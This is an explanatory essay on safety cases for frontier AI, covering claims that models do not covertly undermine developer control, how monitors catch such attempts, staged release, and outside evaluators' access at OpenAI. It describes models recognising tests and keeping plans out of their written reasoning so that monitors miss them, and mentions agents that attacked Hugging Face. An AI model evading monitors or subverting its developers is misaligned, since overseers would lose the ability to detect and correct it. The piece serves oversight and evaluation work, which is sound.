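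OpenAI proposed safety cases for its most capable models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the September 2026 guidelines that keep automated graders from reading a model's reasoning. The evaluation group Apollo Research is now examining four claims that complement them, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. All four concern subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

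1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a model has made ten attempts and a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each one. The monitor is then practically certain to catch at least one, so a clean record is strong evidence that there were no attempts. If the chance is only 10%, the monitor has a 35% chance of missing all ten. A developer therefore has to test the monitor before using a clean record as evidence. The rule about graders also matters here because, if training teaches a model to hide its plans, the fourth claim fails and the third loses most of its support.

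Several claims can also fail together. A model that recognises tests and keeps its plans out of its written reasoning could satisfy the second and third claims and still be unsafe. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, but evidence from inside the model or from its training data might.

OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not release, so a case for release would need further claims, such as that attackers can't easily get around the safeguards. The developer also writes its own case and has an interest in the outcome, so it may overlook objections that a hostile reader would find quickly. METR's May review of Anthropic's report shows how much an outside reader can add.

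### What appears only after release

Some failures are too rare for tests to catch reliably. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions will miss it about 90% of the time. A limited release with a million sessions would produce about ten cases. If monitors catch half of them, the developer learns about the problem while it can still restrict access.

Real users also make requests that testers didn't think of, connect agents to unfamiliar software, and combine harmless-looking requests into a harmful project. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test has fewer chances to do so in ordinary work. These are good reasons to release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra, and to increase access only after reviewing what happened in the previous stage.

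Monitoring works only for failures that a developer can notice and recover from. A developer can learn from five detected failures that each wasted a few hours of someone's time, but even one successful attack on a power grid would do too much harm. A developer also can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a cautious public release could not have prevented the attack. Developers need the same kind of staged access and monitoring inside the company, where new models are often used months before customers see them.

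### Who may check the developer

Most outside checks still depend on the developer's permission. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes access to the companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free access and computing credits. It could hardly do the assessments without them, and a company that disliked its findings could stop inviting it.

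In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine the four claims about subversion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
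- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including cases that the company's own monitors missed.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators have less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage somebody with a complaint. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes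 it independently. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from the reports, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

These terms let the evaluators test claims that OpenAI has agreed to have tested. They are less suited to discovering problems that nobody has listed for testing, and casual conversations and internal messages help most with finding those. OpenAI says no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

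Some authorities have legal powers to examine AI models without a developer's invitation. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and since August 2026 it can fine developers that refuse. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own safety policy, but the policy itself may be inadequate. An authority that wants to know whether a model is safe still has to find people who can elicit the model's abilities and judge its work, and many of those people work for the developers.
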